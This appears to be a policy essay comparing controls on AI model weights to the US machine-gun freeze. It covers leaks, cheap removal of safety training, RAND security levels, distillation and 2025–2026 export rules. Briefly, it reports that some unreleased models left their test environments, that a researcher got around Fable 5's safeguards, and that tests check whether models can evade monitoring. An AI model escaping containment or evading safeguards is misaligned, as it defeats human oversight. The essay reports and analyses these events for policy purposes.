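Tse and colleagues ran into the same problem when they adapted a set of risk rules for closed models to open ones. For medium-risk models, the original rules relied on checking who the customers were, filtering requests and answers, and overseeing where the model ran. All of these require users to reach the model through the developer. Labelling does too, because someone running downloaded weights can leave out the hidden mark that a hosted service can put in its text and images. If a published model later turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the developer can't suspend access as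 it could with a closed model, so Tse and colleagues could only recommend that everyone else prepare for the consequences.

The safeguards trained into the weights are copied with the file, but they are cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. Test results in a registry would therefore describe the model as the developer published it, which may not be the model that people are running. A customer can also weaken a closed model's safeguards if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, but the developer can then detect the change and revoke the altered model.

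Tse and colleagues report that models resist harmful fine-tuning much better when developers filter dangerous material out of the training text than when they try to suppress the knowledge afterwards. A user can still supply some of the missing information through a search tool. Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 model first to vetted security partners, then to users of its hosted service, and released the weights only after it had finished its safety tests. Developers have to take both precautions before they publish the weights, and any rule meant to bind only the developer would also have to apply before then.

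### What withdrawal has achieved

One leaked copy can make weights available to people who aren't on a list of approved holders, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA models. Meta announced them on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers whose applications it accepted. On 3 March, someone posted a BitTorrent link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. The four versions totaled about 219 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second link can transfer in about three minutes.

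Meta sent copyright notices to websites that helped people get the files, and GitHub, the main site for sharing code, took down a popular download tool. This removed some of the easiest routes, but people already exchanging the weights directly with each other could continue, because BitTorrent has no operator who could receive a notice. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. In July, Meta let almost anyone, including most businesses, download LLaMA's successor.

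The notices probably affected companies more than individuals. LLaMA's licence allowed only research, so a firm with lawyers and investors would have been reluctant to build a product openly on leaked files, while a hobbyist had little to fear. A registry would not have helped Meta much. Meta already knew whom it had approved, but the leaked file did not show which of them, if any, had passed it on.

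Developers who voluntarily withdrew a model have not stopped it from being copied either. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2 and removed it soon afterwards, saying it had forgotten to run a required test for toxic output. Other users had already uploaded copies under their own names, as the licence allowed.

### The files for 3D-printed guns

The US government has already faced this problem with guns. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by Cody Wilson, posted the design files for the Liberator, a mostly plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. Within days the State Department told the group to take the files down because posting them online might count as exporting arms without a licence. By then people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times, according to Forbes, and had put copies on file-sharing sites.

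The group took the files down and sued. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to let it publish them. Several states objected, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release the day before it was due. Commerce Department rules written in 2020 now require a licence to post online any file that a printer can use directly to make a gun's frame or receiver.

Seven years of orders and lawsuits made it risky for an American company to publish files for printed guns under its own name, but they did not recover the copies of the Liberator pistol's files that people had already downloaded. They also do not seem to have kept printed guns from criminals, since ATF agents now find printed conversion devices in Texas and elsewhere.

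The gun files were easier to control in one respect, because their user still has to print a physical object, which police can seize and a court can examine. Weights also need hardware to be useful, but computing hardware is legal, has many other uses, and may keep no trace of what ran on it. Weights are much larger than gun files, however, and few people have a spare terabyte and a half on their computer. That should reduce casual copying, though it may not deter people who are determined to get a copy.

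### Weights that nobody has published

A closed list of holders is possible for a model whose weights have never left its developer and a few chosen hosts. Such a list is meant to keep the weights from hostile groups, which, according to an article in Just Security, could run the model without restrictions, modify it for malicious purposes or study it to build a competitor. Even if the weights are secure, anyone with hosted access can still copy the model's answers.

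The usual yardstick for this kind of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND. The report defines five levels by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should probably stop | Rough scale of the attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
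| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | A top state agency on a priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues thought that no developer could yet reach level 5, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. This matters for a freeze because few thieves would spend a million dollars to steal one machine gun, but a foreign government could rationally spend far more than that to steal a frontier model, which costs hundreds of millions to develop.

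Developers say little about where they stand on this scale. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4, it said the new measures covered criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. This suggests something close to level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommended levels from 2 to 4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities were, but a recommendation does not show that the company had reached those levels.

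Anthropic's measures included a limit on outgoing data, which relies on model weights being far larger than the text a model produces. A server that produces 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, sends out roughly 3.5 gigabytes a day. If the network lets nothing more through, a file the size of Kimi K3 would take about 15 months to leave, even if it displaced every legitimate answer, so staff would have a long time to notice. A large service has many such servers, so the limit has to apply to all of them together. It also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive. Developers therefore also need to control who can enter the building and require two people to approve access to the weights. The insider threat includes models as well as employees, since some unreleased models have left their test environments.

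Each additional host adds another place from which the weights can leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each host has a 2 per cent chance of losing them in any year, and that the hosts' risks are independent. The chance of at least one loss within five years is about 10 per cent with one host and about 64 per cent with ten. The machine gun law could leave its class of exempt holders open to newcomers because a careless dealer loses only the guns in the shop, whereas a careless host could leave a model's weights permanently in public circulation, as happened with LLaMA.

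A registry would show an agency how many authorised copies of the weights there were and whom to inspect, and RAND advised keeping both the number of copies and the number of people with access small. But inspection would prove less than it does for guns. An inspector who finds a registered gun in its owner's safe knows that the gun is nowhere else, but one who finds a registered file on a host's server, with the right hash, can't tell from this whether somebody has already copied it.

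Security that eventually fails can still help by delaying a leak. A model that leaks three years after its training may be far behind the frontier, and defenders will have had those years to prepare. The delay is less useful if the model can help someone make a biological weapon, because its instructions would still work just as well.

### Hosts, businesses and chips

If an agency cannot count or recall the copies, it could regulate the places where people use them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a place where a government can enforce a rule on a few actors. For AI models, the main candidates are companies that host them, businesses that use them, and the makers and owners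 of computing hardware.

R Street, a free-market think tank, objects that software has no physical chokepoints. Export officials normally track goods by serial number, assess the security of storage sites and visit to confirm the goods are there. With a hosted AI model, they can track only customers' accounts, each with an email address and an IP address. Users can disguise their location, and an American can pass the model's answers to someone abroad.

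R Street, criticising the June 2026 order that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, was right that a company can't reliably sort millions of users by nationality. But Anthropic controlled the machines that ran both models, so it was able to switch them off for everybody by midnight on the day of the order. A hosted model therefore has a physical chokepoint, although a crude one. R Street's objection applies more strongly to downloaded weights, because their users don't need an account. The day after Anthropic's shutdown, according to an article in Lawfare, the Chinese developer Z.ai released a model that any company could download and run on its own hardware.

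Even when weights are published, most people depend on a host to run them. OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, listed seven providers of Kimi K3 on the day its weights came out. The model's licence requires a hosting business to sign a separate agreement with the developer, Moonshot, before any commercial use if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. If a private company can identify the large hosts and set terms for them, a government probably can too.

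Commercial incentives would also help. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes China's approach as giving away the weights and selling products and services around them. Companies that sell services have customers and bank accounts, so they have something to lose. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls on AI as costly and ineffective, but holds that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to deal with misuse.

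The case for regulating business users is similar. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* proposes that each rule should fall on whoever controls the relevant decision, and would block a release only if safeguards in products and rules on their use could not avert a serious danger in time. For example, a hospital decides which patients' records a model may access, and a bank decides whether a model may move money. Regulators already inspect both, and could ask them to record which weights they run. That would make ordinary use safer, but governments worry more about other users. Such records could miss them, just as licensed gun dealers' reports miss conversion devices made in basements.

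None of this reaches someone who runs a model at home, which is now possible even with the largest models. Downing (2026), in *Homelabber's second-gen Optane build*, reports that a hobbyist got Kimi K3 running on a server with two RTX 3090s, gaming graphics cards first sold in 2020. Such cards can hold only a small fraction of the model. It can still run because, according to the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, it consists largely of 896 specialised parts, called experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token. Only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights are used at any one step, so the rest can stay in slower, cheaper memory. Moving almost half the model into faster memory raised the speed by 41 per cent, to 3.11 tokens a second.

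At that speed, the machine could generate about 269,000 tokens a day. Moonshot's hosted service charges $15 per million tokens, or about $4 for the same output. Few people would build such a machine to save money, so those who build one mostly want the challenge, privacy or independence from a host. A rule on hosts would therefore cover nearly all ordinary use of a large model but miss some of the people most determined to avoid it.

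Serious use at home is much harder. *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* (快刀青衣, 2026) reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. They would cost more than 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million) and draw almost 45 kilowatts, far more than a normal household supply can deliver. *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* (Martindale, 2026) also notes that offering the model at scale requires serious hardware. Anyone buying that much equipment would find it hard to hide from a chip seller or a power company.

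Chips also resemble guns more closely than weights do, because they come from a few factories and can carry serial numbers. But a chip that can run a forbidden model can also run a permitted one or a weather forecast, so finding an unregistered cluster would not prove that anyone had run a forbidden model on it. Some researchers want future chips to report securely what they are running. Chips already in use, including gaming cards like the hobbyist's, would not do this and would form another grandfathered stock. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* (Schiffer, 2026) argues that export controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI. Limiting how much one private group can run unnoticed is a more modest and more realistic aim.

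How much that limit helps depends on the harm. An attacker who wants to probe computer networks with hundreds of copies of a model at once needs a large cluster, or a host willing to rent one, but someone who wants a few pages of advice on growing a pathogen could get it overnight from a machine that generates three tokens a second.

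## Can a fixed list keep up with newly trained models?

A list fixed at a cut-off date limits danger only while people can't easily make equivalents of what is on it. Cheap conversion devices became common about three decades after the machine gun freeze. Equivalents would appear much sooner after an AI freeze, because developers need less computing power each year to train a model of a given ability and can learn from a rival's model without holding its weights.

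### How fast training gets cheaper

Researchers measure the computing power used in training by counting arithmetic operations, and a frontier model can take around 10^26 of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly that requirement falls. They used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, then separated the effect of more computing from the effect of better methods:

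C = k × ln F + b

Here C is a model's ability, F is the number of operations used to train it, and b is the quality of the methods. Models in one family, such as Meta's Llama 2, share their methods, so differences in ability within the family show how much extra computing helps. This effect, k, averaged 0.168 across three Llama families. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Since e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6, a developer could reach the same ability a year later with about a sixth of the computing.

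If a result needs F₀ operations today and efficiency improves g-fold each year, then after t years it needs:

F(t) = F₀ / g^t

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no gain at all to 50-fold, mainly because k is hard to pin down. The Llama 2 family alone implies a fourfold yearly gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold one. For a result that needs 10^26 operations today, those rates give:

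| Yearly gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 20-fold | 5.0 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

Suppose that an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. A thousand of these chips would need almost eight years to complete 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $139 million. At the sixfold rate, three years of progress would cut the time to 13 days and the cost to about $640,000. A thousand H100s is a small fraction of the world's AI computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), that capacity was equivalent to about 20 million H100s by May 2026, and most of it was outside the frontier labs.

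This example assumes that progress continues at the same rate for three years and that test scores reflect the abilities a government worries about. It also leaves out the experiments that precede the final training run. The most doubtful assumption is that efficiency improves equally at every scale, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over its predecessor grows as models get bigger. If other improvements work the same way, a method that saves a lot at 10^26 operations may save much less at 10^23, and small developers would catch up more slowly than the table suggests. They would also fall behind if the leading labs stopped publishing their methods.

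However, matching a known result may be easier than the sixfold figure implies, and this kind of catching up is what matters to a government that freezes access to today's best models. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the computing needed to match an existing level of ability could fall about 60-fold a year. That is probably too high, because the calculation starts from models such as Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of computing to make up for inefficient methods. One commenter on the post thought 16- to 26-fold was reasonable or slightly high.

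### How fast running a model gets cheaper

The cost of using a model at a given level of ability is also falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for $0.0004. The cost of reaching a given score falls by 66 per cent a quarter at first, but by 32 per cent a quarter two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower overall fall, of five- to tenfold a year.

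Most people got these savings by switching to a newer model. Someone who could use only the models on a frozen list would still benefit from cheaper chips and better software, but not from GPT-5.6 Luna or its successors. The freeze would put people who obeyed it at a growing disadvantage to people who didn't. Violators might not need a data centre, because Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

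### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each leading open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. No open-weight model had overtaken it by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind on that date.

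Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete. At that lag, the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones.

The gap does not seem to be closing steadily. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that it reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) extended the trend on one popular index and projected that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin doubted that result because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. Raschka still measured a gap of 93 days on that date.

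All these estimates compare models that the public can use. Labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, as Raschka notes, so open developers may be further behind than the figures show.

Even so, a fixed list would go out of date quickly. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists 18 key open-weight releases from February 2023 to August 2026. A fixed list closed at the end of 2024 would have included eight of them and missed DeepSeek's R1, a major advance in open reasoning models, by less than three weeks.

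These lags date from a period when developers were free to publish. If every country with a leading lab joined the freeze, developers outside the list would have to train in secret, without published weights to build on, and would probably fall further behind. A freeze by the United States alone would do much less, since the best open-weight model is Chinese and about three months ahead of the best American one.

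### Learning from a closed model's answers

Distillation may partly explain why the lag is so short. Another developer sends many questions to a stronger model through that model's hosted service, keeps the good answers and fine-tunes its own model to reproduce them. If the answers show the reasoning, the new model learns to reason in a similar way. Because it starts with successful examples, the second developer doesn't have to repeat the expensive trial and error that the first needed to find that way of reasoning.

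When DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025, it showed how much a model can gain from training on another model's answers. DeepSeek trained one version of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning, or trial and error on problems, and that version scored 47 per cent on a mathematics competition. It fine-tuned another version on R1's answers, and that one scored 72.6 per cent.

A model may need very few of another model's answers to learn a narrow skill. Also in early 2025, a team led by researchers at Stanford fine-tuned a Qwen model of the same size on 1,000 questions with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The model then solved 15 of the 30 problems in the same competition, up from 8.

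Both teams reported their work openly, but companies also accuse rivals of distilling their models without permission. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek doing so. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In the same month, Google described a campaign that had sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts in an attempt to copy its reasoning.

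These accounts come from companies that compete with the developers they accuse, and don't show how much the copied answers improved the rivals' models. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models, so 150,000 exchanges could improve particular skills, but they could not replace the rest of the training, because the copier still needs a capable model to fine-tune.

Developers have responded by making the answers harder to collect and less useful. OpenAI shows users summaries of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, and in 2025 it began requiring identity checks for organisations seeking access to its most advanced models. Anthropic barred companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. After the campaigns it reported in 2026, it also described tighter account checks, tools for detecting distillation and the sharing of warning signs with other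 companies. Resellers can defeat some of these measures by spreading requests over many accounts. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary ones.

A freeze on weights would not stop distillation. Hosted access is supposed to preserve most of a model's benefits under a freeze, but it also makes distillation possible. Grandfathered open-weight models would make distillation even easier by giving copiers a capable model to start from.

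### The smallpox stocks

The closest biological parallel is the control of smallpox. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, it persuaded laboratories to destroy their samples of the virus or hand them over. By the mid-1980s, only two approved laboratories still had known stocks, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. The list of approved laboratories was much shorter than the machine gun registry, and almost every government supported it.

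The list was still incomplete. In 2014, staff clearing out a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, at least two of which still contained live virus. Officials destroyed the vials, which made the list accurate again as far as anyone knew.

They could not have dealt with a rebuilt virus in the same way. In 2018, Canadian researchers described making horsepox, a relative of smallpox not known to harm people, from sequence data without a natural sample. Their work showed that someone with enough skill could recreate such a virus even if every known stock had been destroyed. WHO's advisers had already warned in 2015 that this technology meant the risk of smallpox returning could never be eliminated.

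WHO still forbids anyone to recreate smallpox, and it limits how much of the virus's genetic material other laboratories may hold. Those rules are easier to defend than a freeze on AI models would be, because hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to make smallpox, while thousands of companies have a reason to train a better model. An AI developer also doesn't have to recreate a listed model, because any weights with similar abilities will do, even if they look nothing like the listed ones.

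### Date, computing power or ability?

The 1986 law could use a cut-off date because Congress had already defined a machine gun by what it does. A freeze on AI models would also need to define which models it covered. The main options are to cover all models published after a set date, those trained with more than a set amount of computing, or those that show a certain dangerous ability in tests.

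The table applies each rule on its own to three imaginary models.

| Model | Date | Computing above 10^26 operations | Tested ability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous, published before the cut-off date, 5 × 10^25 operations | Allowed | Allowed | Barred if tests reveal the danger |
| Dangerous, published afterwards, 10^25 operations | Barred | Allowed | Barred if tests reveal the danger |
| Harmless, published afterwards, 2 × 10^26 operations | Barred | Barred | Allowed |

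A cutoff date is the simplest rule to apply, but it would bar a new model for translating Welsh as well as one that could plan an attack. It would also permanently allow any dangerous model that a developer published before that date.

A limit on training compute is attractive because developers know roughly how much they will use before they start. But frontier models can now be trained with less than the best-known limit of 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than this, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that the figure includes training done after the initial training on text, and calls it bad news for international agreements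 that rely on monitoring large clusters. A reply to that post points out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said relying on a limit of 10^26 FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a limit of 10^25 for large developers. At a sixfold yearly gain, that tenfold reduction would offset only about 15 months of progress. A legislature could write a yearly reduction into the law, but the limit would soon cover many ordinary models, and nobody knows the right rate.

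Lawmakers would also have to decide which operations count. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers a related proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist to base limits on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. That measure doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. Radar Digital reports Kaplan's warning that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers to use more reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks. A law that counted only pretraining operations would create the same incentive.

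Testing for dangerous abilities comes closest to measuring what governments fear, and it would catch an efficient or distilled model that used little computing power. But it is hard to know when a model has passed. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In February 2026, after extensive testing, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

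The exact pass mark would matter too. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Zhang reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that other leading open-weight models did about as well. A small change in the pass mark could have barred all of these models or none.

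Anthropic proposes testing what models can do and whether they can evade monitoring, and measuring how much AI contributes to building its successors. Independent evaluators would work inside the labs. A freeze could sensibly use a low computing threshold to decide which models need testing, and the tests to decide which ones developers may publish. This would resemble a licensing system much more than the 1986 law, because officials would have to keep making decisions after the cut-off date.

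### Do old models become less dangerous?

A freeze might not need to keep up with every new model if the models it covered became less dangerous with age. Defenders can use newer models to find and fix the software flaws that an old model could exploit. An attacker with access to newer models would also have little reason to use an old one. For example, few people would now worry much about the LLaMA weights that leaked in 2023.

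But an old model can become more capable without any change to its weights. In 2024, researchers at Princeton built SWE-agent, software that lets a language model search files, edit code and run tests. On a benchmark of real programming problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3 per cent when it was given relevant files and wrote a fix, and 12.5 per cent when it used SWE-agent. Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed improvements of this kind in 2023 and found that most helped as much as a fivefold increase in training computing would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Most of the improvements cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

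Even with better tools, GPT-4 Turbo failed on seven-eighths of the problems. Users can improve an old open-weight model further by retraining it. They can apply reinforcement learning methods that did not exist when its developer published it, or fine-tune it on answers from a newer hosted model.

Whether defenders stay ahead depends on the type of attack. In hacking, newer models help both sides, but Zhang points out that an attacker needs to find only one flaw, while defenders have to guard against all of them. Many hospitals and small firms are also slow to install fixes. Protection against a biological attack usually takes longer still, since someone has to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine or drug.

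An agency would therefore have to retest grandfathered models whenever better tools or training methods appeared. It could remove a model that had become dangerous from the list, but it could not recall the copies. ATF has never faced this problem with registered guns, because an M16 from 1985 still fires at the same rate.

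## What have governments done to close access to AI models?

No government appears to have tried to close a list of permitted AI models the way Congress closed the stock of machine guns, and such a list would need constant revision. The United States has mostly used export controls, which limit what foreigners may receive. The European Union has set duties for developers and given them longer to comply for older models. The most drastic American measure cut off every user of two models for 18 days.

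### The export rule of January 2025

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department added model weights to its export controls. The new category, 4E091, covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company would have needed a licence to send such weights abroad, move them between foreign countries, or hand them to someone else within a foreign country.

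The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes two exclusions. The rule did not cover published weights, or any closed model less powerful than the best published one, even if the closed model's training had exceeded the limit. It would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time someone published a stronger model. If the rule had been in force in November 2026, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would have stopped covering every closed model that Kimi had overtaken. By Raschka's measure, some of those were probably little more than two months old.

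This makes sense for an export control, because withholding weights weaker than what anyone can download achieves little. But the 1986 law does the opposite, since a restricted gun stays restricted however many similar guns are in circulation. The limit of 10^26 operations would also have missed most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, judging by what Kaplan disclosed about their training.

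Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries needed no licence if they met the security conditions, except for exports to countries under an arms embargo. The rule had no cut-off date and did not ban possession of a copy. Weights already on a foreign server could have stayed there, and their holder would have needed a licence only to move them or pass them on.

Because published weights were excluded, a developer that could not get a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer could lawfully have published them for everyone. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, attributes the exclusion to the practical impossibility of containing weights after publication. That is a good reason to exempt models that people have already downloaded, but a weaker reason to exempt future ones, because their weights have not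 yet spread.

### How the rule ended

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Commerce announced a rescission in one version of its press release and the start of one in the other, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the audit office of Congress. The second version was more accurate, because the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

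The 2025 rule stayed on the books for another 18 months. *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (Chemical Facility Security News, 2026) reported that Commerce sent a new rule rescinding parts of it to the White House for review on 26 February 2026, then withdrew the new rule on 13 March. In May, GAO found that the 2025 rule was still legally in effect, although Commerce was acting as if it were not.

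The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission also removed category 4E091. The United States therefore no longer has an export category for model weights. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, but the rescission is already in force.

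During those 18 months the rule was much like silencer registration now: it was still law, but the government had promised not to enforce it. A lapse like this does more lasting damage to a control on weights. If ATF started enforcing silencer registration again, it could at least require owners to register the silencers they had bought in the meantime. But weights that a company sent abroad during a lapse may have been copied many times before enforcement resumes, and the government would have no record of who received them.

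The November rule moved the control from weights to computing power. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide significant computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. The rule adds together data centres that are networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between them.

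This rule gives data centres that were already selling that much computing to such companies 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Systems that recommend products or posts to users are exempt. The rule may slow the training of new models in China and makes large hosted services there harder to run, but it does not restrict copies of weights.

### The June 2026 suspension

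Anthropic's Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic at first gave it only to selected partners. Fable 5 is built on the same model, with safeguards meant to stop users from accessing those abilities. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, a date inferred from eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*.

A week earlier the White House had issued an executive order inviting developers to show advanced models to the government up to 30 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the order expressly created no licensing requirement, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Anthropic had shown Fable to officials early. But after the release a researcher at Amazon found a way around the model's safeguards, and Reddie reports that the finding reached the government through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

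At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Nvidia had received one the year before about chip exports to China. The department can send such a letter without publishing a rule or asking for comments beforehand, so it can act within a day.

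The letter required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The letter therefore covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as one in Paris, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce did not rely on category 4E091, which was still in the regulations at the time. That category controlled the movement of weights, and the weights of Fable and Mythos had not moved. Lawyers disagree about whether the powers Commerce cited instead cover hosted access.

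Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no way to sort its customers by nationality that quickly, so it switched the models off for everyone that evening. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Commerce was in effect asking Anthropic to apply something like the identity checks on machine gun buyers to a service with a vast number of users.

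Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed the government's reasons. The company understood that the method at issue essentially involved asking Fable to read particular code and fix any flaws in it. In a demonstration the company had seen, the method found a few minor flaws that were already known, and the company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It distinguished this from a universal jailbreak, a method that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, which no tester had yet found. Anthropic had an obvious interest in downplaying the problem, but the government gave no details of its concern in its letter, so outsiders could not judge whether the response was proportionate.

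The order's motive was also hard to judge. The administration had been in conflict with Anthropic for months over the military's use of its models, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment. Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether it was aimed at Anthropic or came from an extreme view of national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Whatever the motive, other developers had no published standard for judging whether their own models might be next. The 1986 law is much clearer, since the owner of a registered machine gun needs only a date to determine whether the ban applies to it.

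Two weeks later, on 26 June, Commerce restored access for some users. Lutnick wrote that certain "trusted partners", listed in an annex, could use Mythos 5 without a licence. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter did not cover Fable 5. So for a few days, some organisations could use Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, while the public could not use Fable 5, the safer one. The annex is the closest parallel in this episode to the machine gun law's exempt holders, but Commerce chose each partner itself and published no conditions that others could meet to join.

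Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* records that Commerce ended the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic then began to restore access worldwide. In the meantime, it had changed its privacy policy to let it collect customers' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic collects this information, a future order against foreigners might not cut off its other customers too.

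OpenAI also restricted a launch that month at the government's request, without receiving a letter of this kind. It released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step. It had good reason to agree, because Anthropic had just lost two products in one evening.

### Why the same order would not have worked on published weights

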